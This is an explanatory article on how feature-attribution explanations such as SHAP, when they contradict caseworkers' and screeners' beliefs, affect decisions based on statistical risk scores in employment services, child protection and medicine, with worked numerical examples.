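# How explanations that contradict officials' beliefs affect decisions made with risk scores

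## Risk scores, explanations and the officials who use them

Public agencies in many countries use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to have a bad outcome, such as a year without work or a missed court date. This estimate, a probability between 0 and 1, is called a risk score. Agencies usually turn it into a risk category (low, medium or high), and an official then decides what to do. Many of the models are too complicated for anyone to read directly, so some agencies add an explanation, which is a short list of the features that raised or lowered the score. A feature is one fact about the person that the model uses.

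Officials have their own beliefs about those facts. A counsellor in an employment office may be sure that a college degree helps people find work, and then see "college education" listed among the reasons why a client's risk is high. The contradiction might correct the counsellor's view, or it might lead to a worse decision than the counsellor would have made without the list. The most direct evidence comes from a field experiment in a European employment service in 2019 and 2020. Its result is hard to interpret without knowing where the scores come from and what the lists describe.

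### One job seeker, from registration to support

An invented client, a 58-year-old woman with a college degree whose employer has just closed, registers at her local employment office, where a counsellor enters her details. The office may already hold a lot of information about her. *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment*, by Martínez de Rituerto de Troya, Chen and colleagues, used Portuguese records on 3.5 million people who had registered between 2007 and 2017. The records covered age, schooling, disability, dependants, benefits, past training courses and the number of job offers a person had declined. Employment services differ a lot in how much data their models use. The OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*, an overview of employment services in the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries, reports that the Dutch tool uses 20 items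 and the Flemish one more than 400.

The model returns a score of 0.60 for long-term unemployment, which here means involuntary unemployment lasting twelve months or more. If the model is well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 people with that score will still be out of work a year later. (Some services predict the opposite event, the chance of finding a job, so that a high number is good news.)

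The agency then sorts the scores into categories, whose boundaries it chooses. The Flemish service, VDAB, puts people with less than a 35% chance of finding work within six months in a red group, those from 35% up to 50% in orange, those up to 65% in yellow, and those above that in green. People whose data are too incomplete to score go in a fifth group, black. Two people with scores of 34% and 36% are placed in different groups, although their predicted chances are nearly identical. Suppose our client's office calls any score above 0.50 "high".

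The counsellor can now keep that category or override it by choosing another. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports that counsellors in the service that hosted the field experiment had to run the model at registration but made the final assessment themselves.

Countries use the score differently. In Portugal the counsellor and the client draft a personal development plan together, and the score is one input among several. Flemish counsellors contact the red and black groups first and the others as capacity allows. The Dutch service invites only high-risk clients to an early face-to-face interview. It offers everyone else online services, and a counsellor meets them only if they are still unemployed after six months. So a counsellor who wrongly lowers a client's risk category may deprive them of half a year of help, while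 wrongly raising it uses scarce hours on someone who would have found work anyway.

Employment offices have used such scores for about three decades. Child protection agencies use them to choose which reports to investigate in person, and in criminal justice they guide supervision (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023, *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*). Courts consult them when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and some police forces use them too.

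On average, the models predict better than officials. Bach and colleagues cite Swedish and Swiss work in which models forecast long-term unemployment much more accurately than people did. The usual argument for still giving officials the final decision is that they have information the model lacks. The OECD's *Harnessing the potential of digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to Bulgaria's employment agency, points out that many key factors are hard to capture in data or can't be used for privacy reasons. Portuguese counsellors told Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and colleagues that they gave heavy weight to how motivated a client seemed. The model had no measure of motivation and relied instead on the reasons people had previously given for leaving the register.

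Health is another example. In *Prognoosimudeli OTT kasutamine Eesti Töötukassa töös* (2025), a letter to the national employment service, Estonia's Chancellor of Justice (Õiguskantsler) writes that clients often mention their health in conversation. Staff do not add this to the model's data, but the counsellor may take it into account. (The OECD's overview, relying on a 2021 presentation, lists health among the model's inputs, so either the model has changed or the two sources use the word differently.) The letter also gives a reason unrelated to accuracy for leaving the final decision to counsellors. In finding no breach of clients' fundamental rights, the Chancellor stressed that a counsellor always makes that decision.

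### What a model learns from past cases

Developers train a model of this kind on old registrations whose outcomes the agency already knows. Each record pairs what the office knew about a person on a given date with what happened over the following twelve months. The Portuguese researchers trained their models on data from the years up to 2014 and tested them on data from 2015 and 2016, because a model meant to predict future outcomes should be tested on data from after its training period.

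Logistic regression, the simplest common method, learns one weight per feature. XGBoost, which did best in Portugal, builds a long series of small decision trees, each made of a few yes-or-no questions, and fits each new tree to the earlier trees' errors. Unlike a single weight, the trees let the effect of one feature depend on the others, so a degree can lower the predicted risk for a 30-year-old and raise it for a 58-year-old.

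Headline accuracy figures can mislead. Bach and colleagues found accuracy figures from 60% to 86% in earlier reviews. In their own German data, 15.2% of 643,690 spells of unemployment became long-term, so a model that predicted "not long-term" for every spell would have been right about 85% of the time without identifying any long-term cases.

A model learns any pattern that helps it predict, whatever the cause. Suppose the old records show that graduates over 56 stayed out of work longer. Employers may be unwilling to pay their salaries, the graduates may hold out for jobs at their former level, or those who register may be the ones who couldn't find work through their own contacts. The model can't distinguish these explanations and doesn't have to in order to predict. Past help further obscures the causes, because a group that once received effective intensive support will look low-risk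 in the data. Tešić and Hahn (2022) point out that most AI systems capture only associations, and that reading these as causes is unjustified.

Bach and colleagues built several models that predicted about equally well but differed considerably in the features they relied on and the people they flagged as high-risk. An explanation therefore describes only one model, and an equally good model might have produced a different list of features for the same client.

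### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The most important explanation method here is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It uses a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one person and the average prediction. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, define a feature's credit as its marginal contribution, averaged over all possible subsets of the other features.

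The arithmetic is easy to follow with two features. Suppose the model uses only "college" and "over 56", and produces these predictions for our client as it learns more about her:

| What the model knows about her | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the average prediction) | 0.30 |
| College only | 0.28 |
| Over 56 only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.60 |

There are two orders in which to reveal the facts. Start with college, and the prediction moves from 0.30 to 0.28, a change of −0.02; adding age then takes it from 0.28 to 0.60, a change of +0.32. Start with age, and the prediction first rises by 0.20, to 0.50, and college then adds another 0.10. SHAP averages each feature's change over the two orders:

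- college: (−0.02 + 0.10) / 2 = +0.04
- over 56: (0.32 + 0.20) / 2 = +0.26

The credits sum to 0.30, the difference between her prediction of 0.60 and the average of 0.30. The procedure is the same with more features, but the number of orders grows rapidly (ten features have more than 3.6 million), so the software uses shortcuts. For XGBoost models, one shortcut computes the credits exactly.

On its own, her degree lowers the prediction from 0.30 to 0.28. SHAP still shows it as raising her risk, because among people over 56 a degree goes with a higher prediction, and that effect outweighs the first when SHAP averages the two. A counsellor who believes that graduates generally have a lower risk would be right about this model, but the explanation on the screen would appear to contradict them.

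Wan and colleagues discuss two weaknesses of SHAP, both from a 2020 analysis by Kumar and others. One is that credits shift when someone adds a correlated feature to the model. Suppose the model also records eligibility for a wage subsidy that everyone over 56 can get and nobody else can. The new feature adds no information, nothing about our client or the labour market has changed, and her score stays at 0.60. But SHAP now splits credit between age and the subsidy. Age drops from +0.26 to +0.12, the subsidy gets +0.12, and college rises from +0.04 to +0.06. If the screen has room for only the top few features, a split like this can push an important one off the list. Wan and colleagues worry in particular that spreading credit across many features that depend on a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, will hide that characteristic's importance.

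The other weakness is that the baseline is the average prediction. A credit of +0.04 is relative to that average, which may not correspond to any real person, and an official who sees a score and a list of features does not see it. Counsellors presumably compare a client with other people they have dealt with, and a different comparison gives a different number. In the example, the degree would account for +0.10 if it were measured against the average for people over 56, which is 0.50.

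Even flawless credits would describe only the model. The line "over 56: raises risk" describes how the software arrived at 0.60, but Wan and colleagues argue that officials easily mistake it for an explanation of why older people struggle to find work.

LIME, a rival method, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's predictions for cases close to the one being explained, and uses the linear model as the explanation.

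### Employment services that explain their scores

Employment services commonly score job seekers. In an OECD survey of 41 services in spring 2023, 78% had some tool for profiling job seekers, or sorting them by their prospects of finding work, and roughly one in six used machine learning to do it. The OECD advises Bulgaria to show counsellors the factors behind a score as well as the number. European data-protection law also encourages this kind of explanation.

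Among the services with recent documentation, Estonia's has gone furthest. Its counsellors have had a machine-learning tool called OTT since 2020, and the Õiguskantsler's letter of May 2025 describes a display of the ten main factors behind each client's estimated prospects. The OECD's *OTT2* (2026), an entry in the organisation's catalogue of AI policies, describes a successor that updates the score as a client's situation changes and shows how the main factors shift over time. In a pilot that began in April 2026, the service planned to drop mandatory counselling for the roughly 20% of new clients with the lowest risk. The entry gives the old tool's accuracy as over 95% and the new one's expected accuracy as more than 98%, which the pilot is meant to test. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of clients would have found work anyway. Neither the letter nor the entry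 names the method that produces the explanations.

The evidence from elsewhere is less complete. In September 2025, the Flemish employment service was still sorting job seekers by their estimated chance of finding work within six months, with the same 35% cut-off (VDAB, 2025). Sweden's employment service launched a system in 2020 to help decide who enters a support programme, and *Too Far Away from the Job Market* analyses the wording of the rationales for its decisions. Räz (2025), in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, tested models on Swiss administrative data and found that explainable boosting machines, which people can inspect directly without a separate explanation method, predicted nearly as well as the best opaque models.

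In Estonia, newer staff were more likely than experienced staff to use the first version of OTT. The OECD entry attributes this to developers building the tool without involving counsellors. Another possible explanation is that experienced counsellors have firmer beliefs about who finds work, which could make them less willing to use the tool when its list of factors contradicts those beliefs. The entry has no data that could separate the two explanations.

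## What it means for an explanation to contradict a belief

Wan and colleagues define the contradiction with two arrows. The counsellor's prior belief links a feature value to an outcome, written {U = u₀} → −1. Here U is a feature, u₀ is the value it takes for this client, and −1 stands for avoiding long-term unemployment. After seeing the model's output, the counsellor attributes the opposite link to the algorithm, {U = u₀} → 1, where 1 stands for long-term unemployment. For the 58-year-old graduate:

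- the counsellor's belief: {education = college} → avoids long-term unemployment
- the link attributed to the algorithm: {education = college} → long-term unemployment

An explanation contradicts an official's belief when, for at least one feature it displays, the official thinks the feature points to one outcome and understands the model to be treating it as a sign of another. Only the direction counts, so someone who thinks that age matters a little, and sees that it moved the score a lot in the direction they expected, may be surprised, but their belief hasn't been contradicted. Because the definition depends on how the official understands the model, a counsellor who misreads what the model is doing can experience a contradiction that a statistician wouldn't find.

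Wan and colleagues allow the arrow in this notation to stand for either a causal claim or a simple rule of thumb. A counsellor who agrees that "college lowers the risk" could mean that graduates as a group do better, that a graduate does better than a non-graduate of the same age, or that getting a degree would improve a given person's chances. Most of the hard cases below arise because one of these claims can be true while another is false.

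### Agreeing with the score and rejecting the reasons

A contradicting explanation is easy to confuse with a disagreement over the score. The invented client could produce any of these four reactions to a "high" rating:

| | The listed reasons fit the counsellor's beliefs | One listed reason contradicts a belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Counsellor agrees that her risk is high** | "I expected a long search because of her age." | "I expected a long search because of her age, but the degree will help her." |
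| **Counsellor thinks her risk is lower** | "The reasons are sound, but she told me about a job offer." | "The degree makes her employable, so the score is too high." |

People sometimes agree with a model's prediction but question its explanation. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud over a model's predictions. Some judged from a census profile whether a person earned more than $50,000, while others guessed a profession from an online biography. One participant reached the same answer as the model but remarked on how much weight it had given to age.

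Participants had first answered every case alone. With lists of features on the screen, there were 95 cases in which the participant's first answer and the model's prediction were both right. In six of them, the participant switched to the wrong answer, mainly because they disagreed with something in the explanation, such as a feature's exact weight. In ten biography cases, participants switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one, and in four of those they did so while disagreeing with the explanation. The numbers are small, and much of this disagreement was about weight or relevance, but these cases show that people can agree with a score while disagreeing with the reasons given for it.

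Officials can also object to an explanation that contradicts nothing they believe. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with child-protection screeners in a Colorado county, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A model scored each report from 1 to 20 according to how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years. The researchers built a display, also called Sibyl, that used SHAP to show how much each fact had raised or lowered the score. Thirteen screeners tried it on simulated data and explained what had made them trust the model more or less. Among the answers from those with little trust, three were objections to the score, two to the weight given to particular facts, and three to the model's failure to consider an important fact. The researchers had no separate category for objections that a fact had moved the score in the wrong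 direction.

One screener did complain about direction. The display showed two parents' missing birth dates as strongly lowering the risk, which the screener couldn't imagine was "protective". Whether this counts as a contradiction depends on what the screener thought beforehand. Someone who regards a missing date as a clerical gap has no arrow for it at all, and need not give up any belief to accept the model's pattern. Someone who treats gaps in a family's record as a warning sign does. (Missing data can be informative. Perhaps the agency had recorded little about these parents because it had seldom dealt with them.)

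An expected feature that is missing from the list is harder to interpret. The model may not use it, its effect on the score may be too small to make the list, or the display may exclude it by design. In the employment-service experiment, the screen for a high-risk client listed only features that had raised the score, so a counsellor who expected a strength to appear learned nothing from its absence. Such a screen can contradict the belief that a feature lowers risk, but not the belief that a feature raises it.

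When features are related, an official may not know which line of the explanation to compare with their belief. The Colorado model recorded a child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no age bands, so a band could receive a large credit while the number received none. Zytek and colleagues added the credits together and showed one line for age.

### When the belief and the model are both right

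Consider a new invented population, in which half of the job seekers are graduates. Young people make up 90% of the graduates but only 20% of the non-graduates. The table gives the share of each group who become long-term unemployed:

| | Young | Old | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Non-graduates | 10% | 35% | 30% |

Graduates do worse within each age group but better overall. The overall figure is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 65% = 20% for graduates and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 35% = 30% for non-graduates. Most graduates belong to the age group that finds work quickly, which outweighs their disadvantage within each group. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

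A counsellor who has seen thousands of clients may well have noticed, correctly, that graduates are less likely to stay unemployed. A model that uses both age and education will, also correctly, give a graduate a higher score than a non-graduate of the same age. It is a mistake to think the explanation contradicts what the counsellor has noticed.

The counsellor knows that the client is 58, so the relevant comparison for the decision is 65% against 35%. The belief that graduates generally do well is true, but it is based mostly on young graduates, so using it to lower the client's rating would be a mistake. Neither figure shows whether the degree itself harms anyone's chances.

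In this population, even the sign shown for a degree can depend on which of two common methods SHAP uses to fill in the features it has not yet revealed. For example, a young graduate has a predicted risk of 15%, against an average of 25%. Suppose SHAP reveals the degree first. If it fills in age from graduates alone, the prediction falls from 25% to 20%. If it fills in age from all job seekers, ignoring the fact that graduates are mostly young, the prediction rises to 37.5%. After averaging over both orders of revealing age and degree, the degree's contribution is about −2 percentage points under the first method and +7.5 under the second.

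So the same model, client and score can produce an explanation that agrees with the counsellor or one that contradicts them, depending on the method used. For an old graduate, though, both methods give a positive credit, about +11 and +14 points. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) calls the method that respects correlations "true to the data" and the other "true to the model", and argues that the right choice depends on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the question as a source of controversy. A counsellor who sees a plus sign next to "college education" cannot tell which method produced it.

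### When the model is right about the past and wrong for the decision

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the methods produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, so a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death contradicts their belief. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that such a rule reflected a real pattern in patient data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia.

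The doctors' belief was right, and the model described past deaths correctly. But the model was unsuitable for deciding which patients to send home. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low scores would have withheld the treatment that made those scores low. An employment service would make the same mistake if it cut support for a group that looks low-risk only because of that support.

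The researchers rejected their most accurate models, which were neural networks, because nobody could inspect them for other patterns of this kind. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 9,847 patients in the project. It showed the asthma pattern again and also gave lower risks to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The team suspects that earlier and more aggressive care explains these two patterns as well, and would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirms it.

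In this case the contradiction exposed a dangerous flaw before any patient was harmed. But the researchers who noticed it were examining the whole model and could consult doctors. An admitting doctor who saw "asthma: lowers risk" beside one patient's score would have had much less opportunity to work out what was wrong.

Experts, too, can mistake an association for a cause. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found that the odds of death were 22% lower for patients with asthma. It then concluded that asthma "reduced the risk of death by 22%", which treats the association as an effect and the odds as a risk.

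### When the comparison is hidden

The Sibyl display could show a child's two past referrals to child protection as lowering the score. A screener would reasonably think past referrals are a bad sign, and the model does give higher scores for more referrals. But SHAP measures each feature's contribution relative to an average, and the average child in these data had more than two referrals, so having only two is shown as lowering the score.

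Suppose, for example, that each past referral adds 2 percentage points to the predicted risk and that the average referred child has four. Relative to that average, a child's two past referrals change the predicted risk by 2 × (2 − 4) = −4 points. Relative to a child who has never been referred, the same two referrals add 4 points. The screen shows the comparison with the average, but the screener is thinking of the comparison with a child who has never been referred.

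Here the belief and the model are both sound, but the screener misreads the explanation. It still counts as a contradicting explanation under the definition, because the screener thinks the model treats referrals as lowering a child's risk. In MIT News' *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, Zytek gives a similar example with three referrals and warns that a screener may stop trusting a model that is working correctly. Unlike the asthma problem, this one needs no change to the model. A line reading "two past referrals, fewer than the average referred child" would remove most of the confusion.

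### Finding out what an official believed

To tell whether an explanation contradicts an official's belief, researchers need to know what the official believed before seeing it. They can ask the official, infer the belief from the official's overrides of the risk score, or assume it from professional norms.

The most direct way to learn what officials believe is to ask them, which can show whether each person thinks a given feature raises or lowers risk. Asking again after they see an explanation lets researchers measure how much their beliefs changed. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) recorded participants' beliefs before and after they saw the results of data analyses, and found that participants gave less weight to a result that disagreed with their prior belief.

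The answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the invented population above, "Do graduates have a lower risk?" and "Does a 58-year-old graduate have a lower risk than a 58-year-old without a degree?" have opposite correct answers, and a counsellor could answer both correctly. People may also invent an opinion because someone asked for one. Conversely, some beliefs come to mind only when an explanation prompts them, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. No earlier questionnaire would have found those beliefs, and strictly speaking they are not prior beliefs.

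Asking officials what they believe can also change their behaviour. Chen, Liao and colleagues warn that people who have just stated their own decision may be less inclined to follow the model's. They had participants complete all 16 cases alone before repeating them with the model's help, and many participants didn't notice that the cases were the same. An agency could ask its staff weeks in advance. In child protection it might not need a questionnaire, because the Colorado screeners already discussed risk and protective factors routinely. Recording the factors they discuss before anyone sees the score would capture at least some of their beliefs.

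Inferring beliefs from overrides suits a field experiment because it uses real decisions and researchers don't have to question the counsellors. If counsellors keep lowering the model's ratings for graduates, they presumably think graduates do better than the model predicts, but they may not think a degree lowers risk. For example, if the model adds 20 points for a feature and a counsellor would add only 10, the counsellor will tend to override downwards even though they also think the feature raises risk.

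The employment-service data seem to contain examples of this. In their earlier paper on the experiment, Wan and colleagues found that past long-term unemployment and receipt of a social integration subsidy were each associated with both higher final ratings from counsellors and downward overrides. The overrides alone would suggest that counsellors saw these features as good signs, which is hard to believe. The final ratings are also imperfect evidence, since counsellors gave them after seeing the model's. College education was not among the seven features that best accounted for the final ratings, so we can't tell from those ratings what counsellors thought about it.

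Counsellors' overrides are an imperfect guide to their beliefs. A counsellor can lower a "high" rating but can't raise it, so features that are common among people rated high will tend to appear in downward overrides, whatever counsellors think of those features. Overrides can also reflect facts that the model lacks. If graduates tend to seem more motivated in interviews, a counsellor who responds only to motivation will appear to have a belief about degrees. Pooling everyone's overrides also produces a single collective belief that some counsellors may not share.

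Inferring beliefs from professional norms takes the least effort. Training materials and common practice indicate what a profession regards as dangerous, and screeners generally treat very young children as more vulnerable. But individuals depart from the norm, and a norm about how to treat people can differ from a belief about what will happen to them. In the pneumonia project, for example, an outsider would have assumed that doctors would reject the rule as false, given how seriously they take asthma. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, reports that the researchers asked the doctors, who thought it over and replied that the pattern was probably real, because asthmatics notice breathing trouble early, reach care sooner and get more aggressive treatment.

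## When a contradicting explanation should improve a decision

The model computes the score before a counsellor reads the list of features, so a contradicting explanation can improve accuracy only by prompting good overrides of the risk category or preventing bad ones. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) describes a small exception at the Swedish employment service, where caseworkers can correct a client's data and rerun the model. A list that drew attention to a wrong entry could therefore lead to a new score.

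### Which overrides raise accuracy

Let q be the probability that a client in the high category becomes long-term unemployed, given everything the official knows, including the model's score. The final assessment will be right with probability q if the official keeps the category and 1 − q if the official overrides it, so overriding raises expected accuracy when q is below one half.

That threshold assumes that both errors are equally bad. Suppose a missed case (an overridden client who becomes long-term unemployed) does harm M, and a false alarm (a client kept at "high" who does not) does harm F. For a client with risk q, the expected harm is q × M from overriding and (1 − q) × F from retaining, so overriding does less expected harm when q < F / (F + M). If a missed case is three times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops to one quarter. An official should then retain "high"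 for a client with a 40% risk, even though the category will probably turn out wrong.

Now consider 100 invented clients in the high category, of whom 60 will become long-term unemployed. The table counts both errors equally.

| What counsellors do | Overridden clients who become long-term unemployed | Overridden clients who don't | Correct assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain all 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
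| Override 20 | 9 | 11 | 51 + 11 = 62 |
| Override 30, choosing badly | 18 | 12 | 42 + 12 = 54 |
| Override 30, choosing well | 12 | 18 | 48 + 18 = 66 |

Suppose counsellors override 20 clients' classifications when they see only the category, and a contradicting explanation prompts them to override 30. Accuracy could fall from 62% to 54% or rise to 66%, depending on which clients they choose. In the worse case, 18 of the 30 become long-term unemployed. That is 60%, the same share as in the whole group, so the counsellors did no better than if they had chosen at random. Random overrides lower accuracy because the model is right about most of these clients. To improve on the model, an official has to find clients whose risk is below 50% in a group whose average risk is 60%.

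A contradicting explanation can also lead counsellors to override the risk score less often. If they dropped ten of their original 20 overrides, and six of those ten clients became long-term unemployed, accuracy would rise from 62% to 64%. So counting overrides isn't enough to tell whether an explanation helped.

### What the official has to know

Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated for every group of people who share the same recorded features, and the cut-off for "high" is again 0.50. Given those features, everyone rated high then has a risk above one half. A counsellor who knows only those features can't expect to improve accuracy by overriding any of these ratings. Overriding can help only if the counsellor has information the model lacks, or if the model has learned poorly from its data, as real models do to some extent.

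An explanation can also help by correcting a false belief that was causing bad overrides. In the invented population described earlier, 65% of older graduates become long-term unemployed. Half of older graduates hold out for a job at their former salary, and 90% of those become long-term unemployed, compared with 40% of those who would accept less. The model has no record of what pay people would accept. A counsellor who thinks a degree protects people at any age has been overriding the "high" rating for all older graduates. Twenty more older graduates now register, ten from each group, and the screen lists "college education" as raising their risk.

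| The counsellor's response to the list | Correct assessments out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Dismisses it and overrides all 20 | 7 |
| Accepts it and retains "high" for all 20 | 13 |
| Asks about pay and overrides the ten who would accept less | 9 + 6 = 15 |

Accepting the contradiction nearly doubles the number of correct assessments. The counsellor does better still by wondering why a degree would raise anyone's risk. The screen has no information about pay, but the counsellor can guess from experience that pay has something to do with it and ask the client.

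A colleague might already ask about pay and override the score only for the ten flexible clients. If the same list leads this colleague to keep "high" for everyone, correct assessments fall from 15 to 13. Officials can benefit reliably only if they can tell whether a contradiction comes from their own mistake or from a gap in the model's data, and a list of features with plus and minus signs looks the same in both cases.

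### The most an explanation can be worth

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to calculate the most that any explanation could improve a decision. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how often each outcome follows each combination of facts and always picks the best action. If this person already has the client's features and the model's prediction, an explanation adds nothing. Software computes the explanation from those two, so seeing it can't change the probability of the outcome.

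Real officials fall short of this ideal, and Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers them an explanation assumes this. The counsellor in the example had every client's age and education on file but didn't know how the two combine. An explanation can make such a pattern easier to see.

The most an explanation can add is the difference between the best possible decisions using all the available facts and the best possible decisions treating every case alike. For the 20 older graduates, the best uniform choice is to retain "high" for everyone, which gives 13 correct assessments. The best use of all the facts gives 15, so the facts add at most two. The counsellor who had been overriding everyone could gain eight, but six of those would need only a note that most older graduates in the high category stay unemployed for a year. Guo and colleagues warn of the same problem in experiments.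 If people do worse than they would by treating all cases alike, a large gain from explanations may only mean that nobody had told them the average.

They also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that LIME picked out as important to the model's prediction raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by about 7. So people who do better with an explanation may not be using the reasons in it. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. They could already do this by reading the reviews, and none of the explanations changed their accuracy by more than about two points.

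Explanations can help most when officials neglect facts that the model uses well. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests designing explanations to direct attention to such facts. The combination of age and education would be an example.

A list computed from the model's data cannot contain facts that only the official has. But those facts raise the limit on what the official and the model could achieve together, as *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) points out. A model's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the relevant quantity is usually the joint value of the model's information and the person's.

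### Whether officials know things the model doesn't

The Flemish employment service provides some evidence that they do. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, compared job seekers whom the algorithm selected for counselling with those whom counsellors selected and those who selected themselves. Counsellors appeared to have valuable information about people's job prospects beyond the risk score. (The service used the algorithm to assign only a small fraction of the job seekers.)

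*Predicting Re-Employment* (Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2024) compared a machine-learning model's predictions with the expectations of job seekers in Germany and their caseworkers. The job seekers' estimates sometimes contained information that the model had missed, and so, to a lesser extent, did the caseworkers'. Some of what a caseworker can add to the model's prediction may therefore come from asking the job seeker.

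Rambjer objects that neither study accounts for the effect of caseworkers' decisions on outcomes. If a counsellor picks someone for counselling and it shortens that person's search, the result reflects the counselling as well as any foresight the counsellor had. The evidence that officials have private information is therefore suggestive, and it doesn't show that they use that information well.

Rambjer's own study suggests they often don't. It covers about 130,000 decisions by 892 Swedish caseworkers on people who became unemployed in 2022. The Swedish model recommends that a client search for work independently or join a support programme, and the caseworker makes the final choice. Clients book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will meet, so differences between caseworkers' results are unlikely to come from differences between their clients.

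Rambjer looked at the people whom caseworkers left to search for work on their own. For a given number of programme places, a higher employment rate in this group means that more of the places went to people who would have struggled without them. The group's employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had always followed the model, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the model. Yet the model was not very good, since by the employment service's own figures it classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification.

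Poor prediction doesn't fully explain this. Caseworkers sometimes kept a client out of a recommended programme because they expected the client to find work soon. These clients found work more often than randomly selected clients would have, although beating random selection is easier than beating the model. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were partly pursuing aims other than helping the people at highest risk.

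### Whether people can tell when the model is right

Officials also need to know when to trust their own information over the model's. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations help with this in an experiment with 257 medical students in China. For each of 15 real clinical cases, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, received advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The advice was right about 73% of the time. Some students, chosen at random, received only the advice, while others also received reasons for it, such as the symptoms that pointed to appendicitis.

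Accuracy here means the probability that a student assigned to the correct diagnosis. According to the paper's abstract, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. The main table gives different figures, a gain of 6.3 points and a loss of 4.9. Because the advice was usually right, explanations raised average accuracy by about three points.

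Explanations had much larger effects when the advice contradicted the student's first diagnosis. They raised accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4% when the student was wrong and the advice was right, but lowered it from 35.7% to 21.3% when the student was right and the advice was wrong. With effects of this size, explanations raise overall accuracy in such cases only if the advice is right in more than about 51% of them.

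Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the students thought the advice was from how far they changed their answers. Without explanations, the students treated right advice as 84% accurate and wrong advice as 76% accurate, so they could tell them apart to some extent. With explanations, the figures were 88% and 79%, so the gap hardly widened. Explanations mostly made students rely more on advice, whether it was right or wrong.

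If counsellors responded in the same way, the effect on accuracy would depend on how good their overrides already were. In the example of 100 clients, counsellors who saw no explanation overrode the model's predictions for 20, and the model was right about only 9 of those. Relying more on the model across the board would therefore have lowered accuracy. It would have raised accuracy if the counsellors had been choosing at random which predictions to override.

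However, the students' conflicts were about the diagnosis, and the experiment did not record whether any of the listed reasons contradicted a belief. A student who reads "diagnosis B because of a raised white cell count" probably accepts that such a count points towards B, whereas a counsellor who reads that a degree raises a client's risk may find the reason absurd and rely on the model less. The experiment shows that people can fail to separate good advice from bad when they find the reasons plausible, but not what happens when they find them implausible.

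### When support changes the outcome

The threshold of one half also assumes that the official's decision doesn't affect the client's risk. In an employment service it should, because clients placed in the high-risk category get help meant to lower their risk.

Let q₁ be a client's risk if the official retains "high" and she gets help, and q₀ her risk if the official overrides it and she doesn't. Retaining will turn out accurate with probability q₁, and overriding with probability 1 − q₀. Overriding therefore raises measured accuracy whenever q₀ + q₁ is less than 1. (If help makes no difference, the two risks are equal and the threshold is one half again.)

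Suppose a client's risk is 55% without support and 30% with it. Overriding has a 45% chance of being accurate and retaining only a 30% chance, so an official who cared only about accuracy would override. But that would deny the client support that cuts her risk by 25 percentage points. If the support had no effect, her risk would stay at 55% and retaining would be more accurate.

An explanation could therefore raise accuracy but lead to worse decisions, or the reverse. This matters more when support closely follows the category and works well. If counsellors give everyone similar help, or the help has little effect, accuracy is a reasonable measure of whether they judged the risk correctly.

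### Helping those at highest risk or those who gain most

Even a perfect forecast of who will struggle doesn't settle who should get help. Rambjer describes the choice with a simple formula. Let y₀ be a person's chance of finding work without a programme and y₁ their chance with it, so that the programme's effect on them is y₁ − y₀. The value of giving that person a place is

α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)(y₁ − y₀),

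where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that the policymaker puts on need as opposed to benefit.

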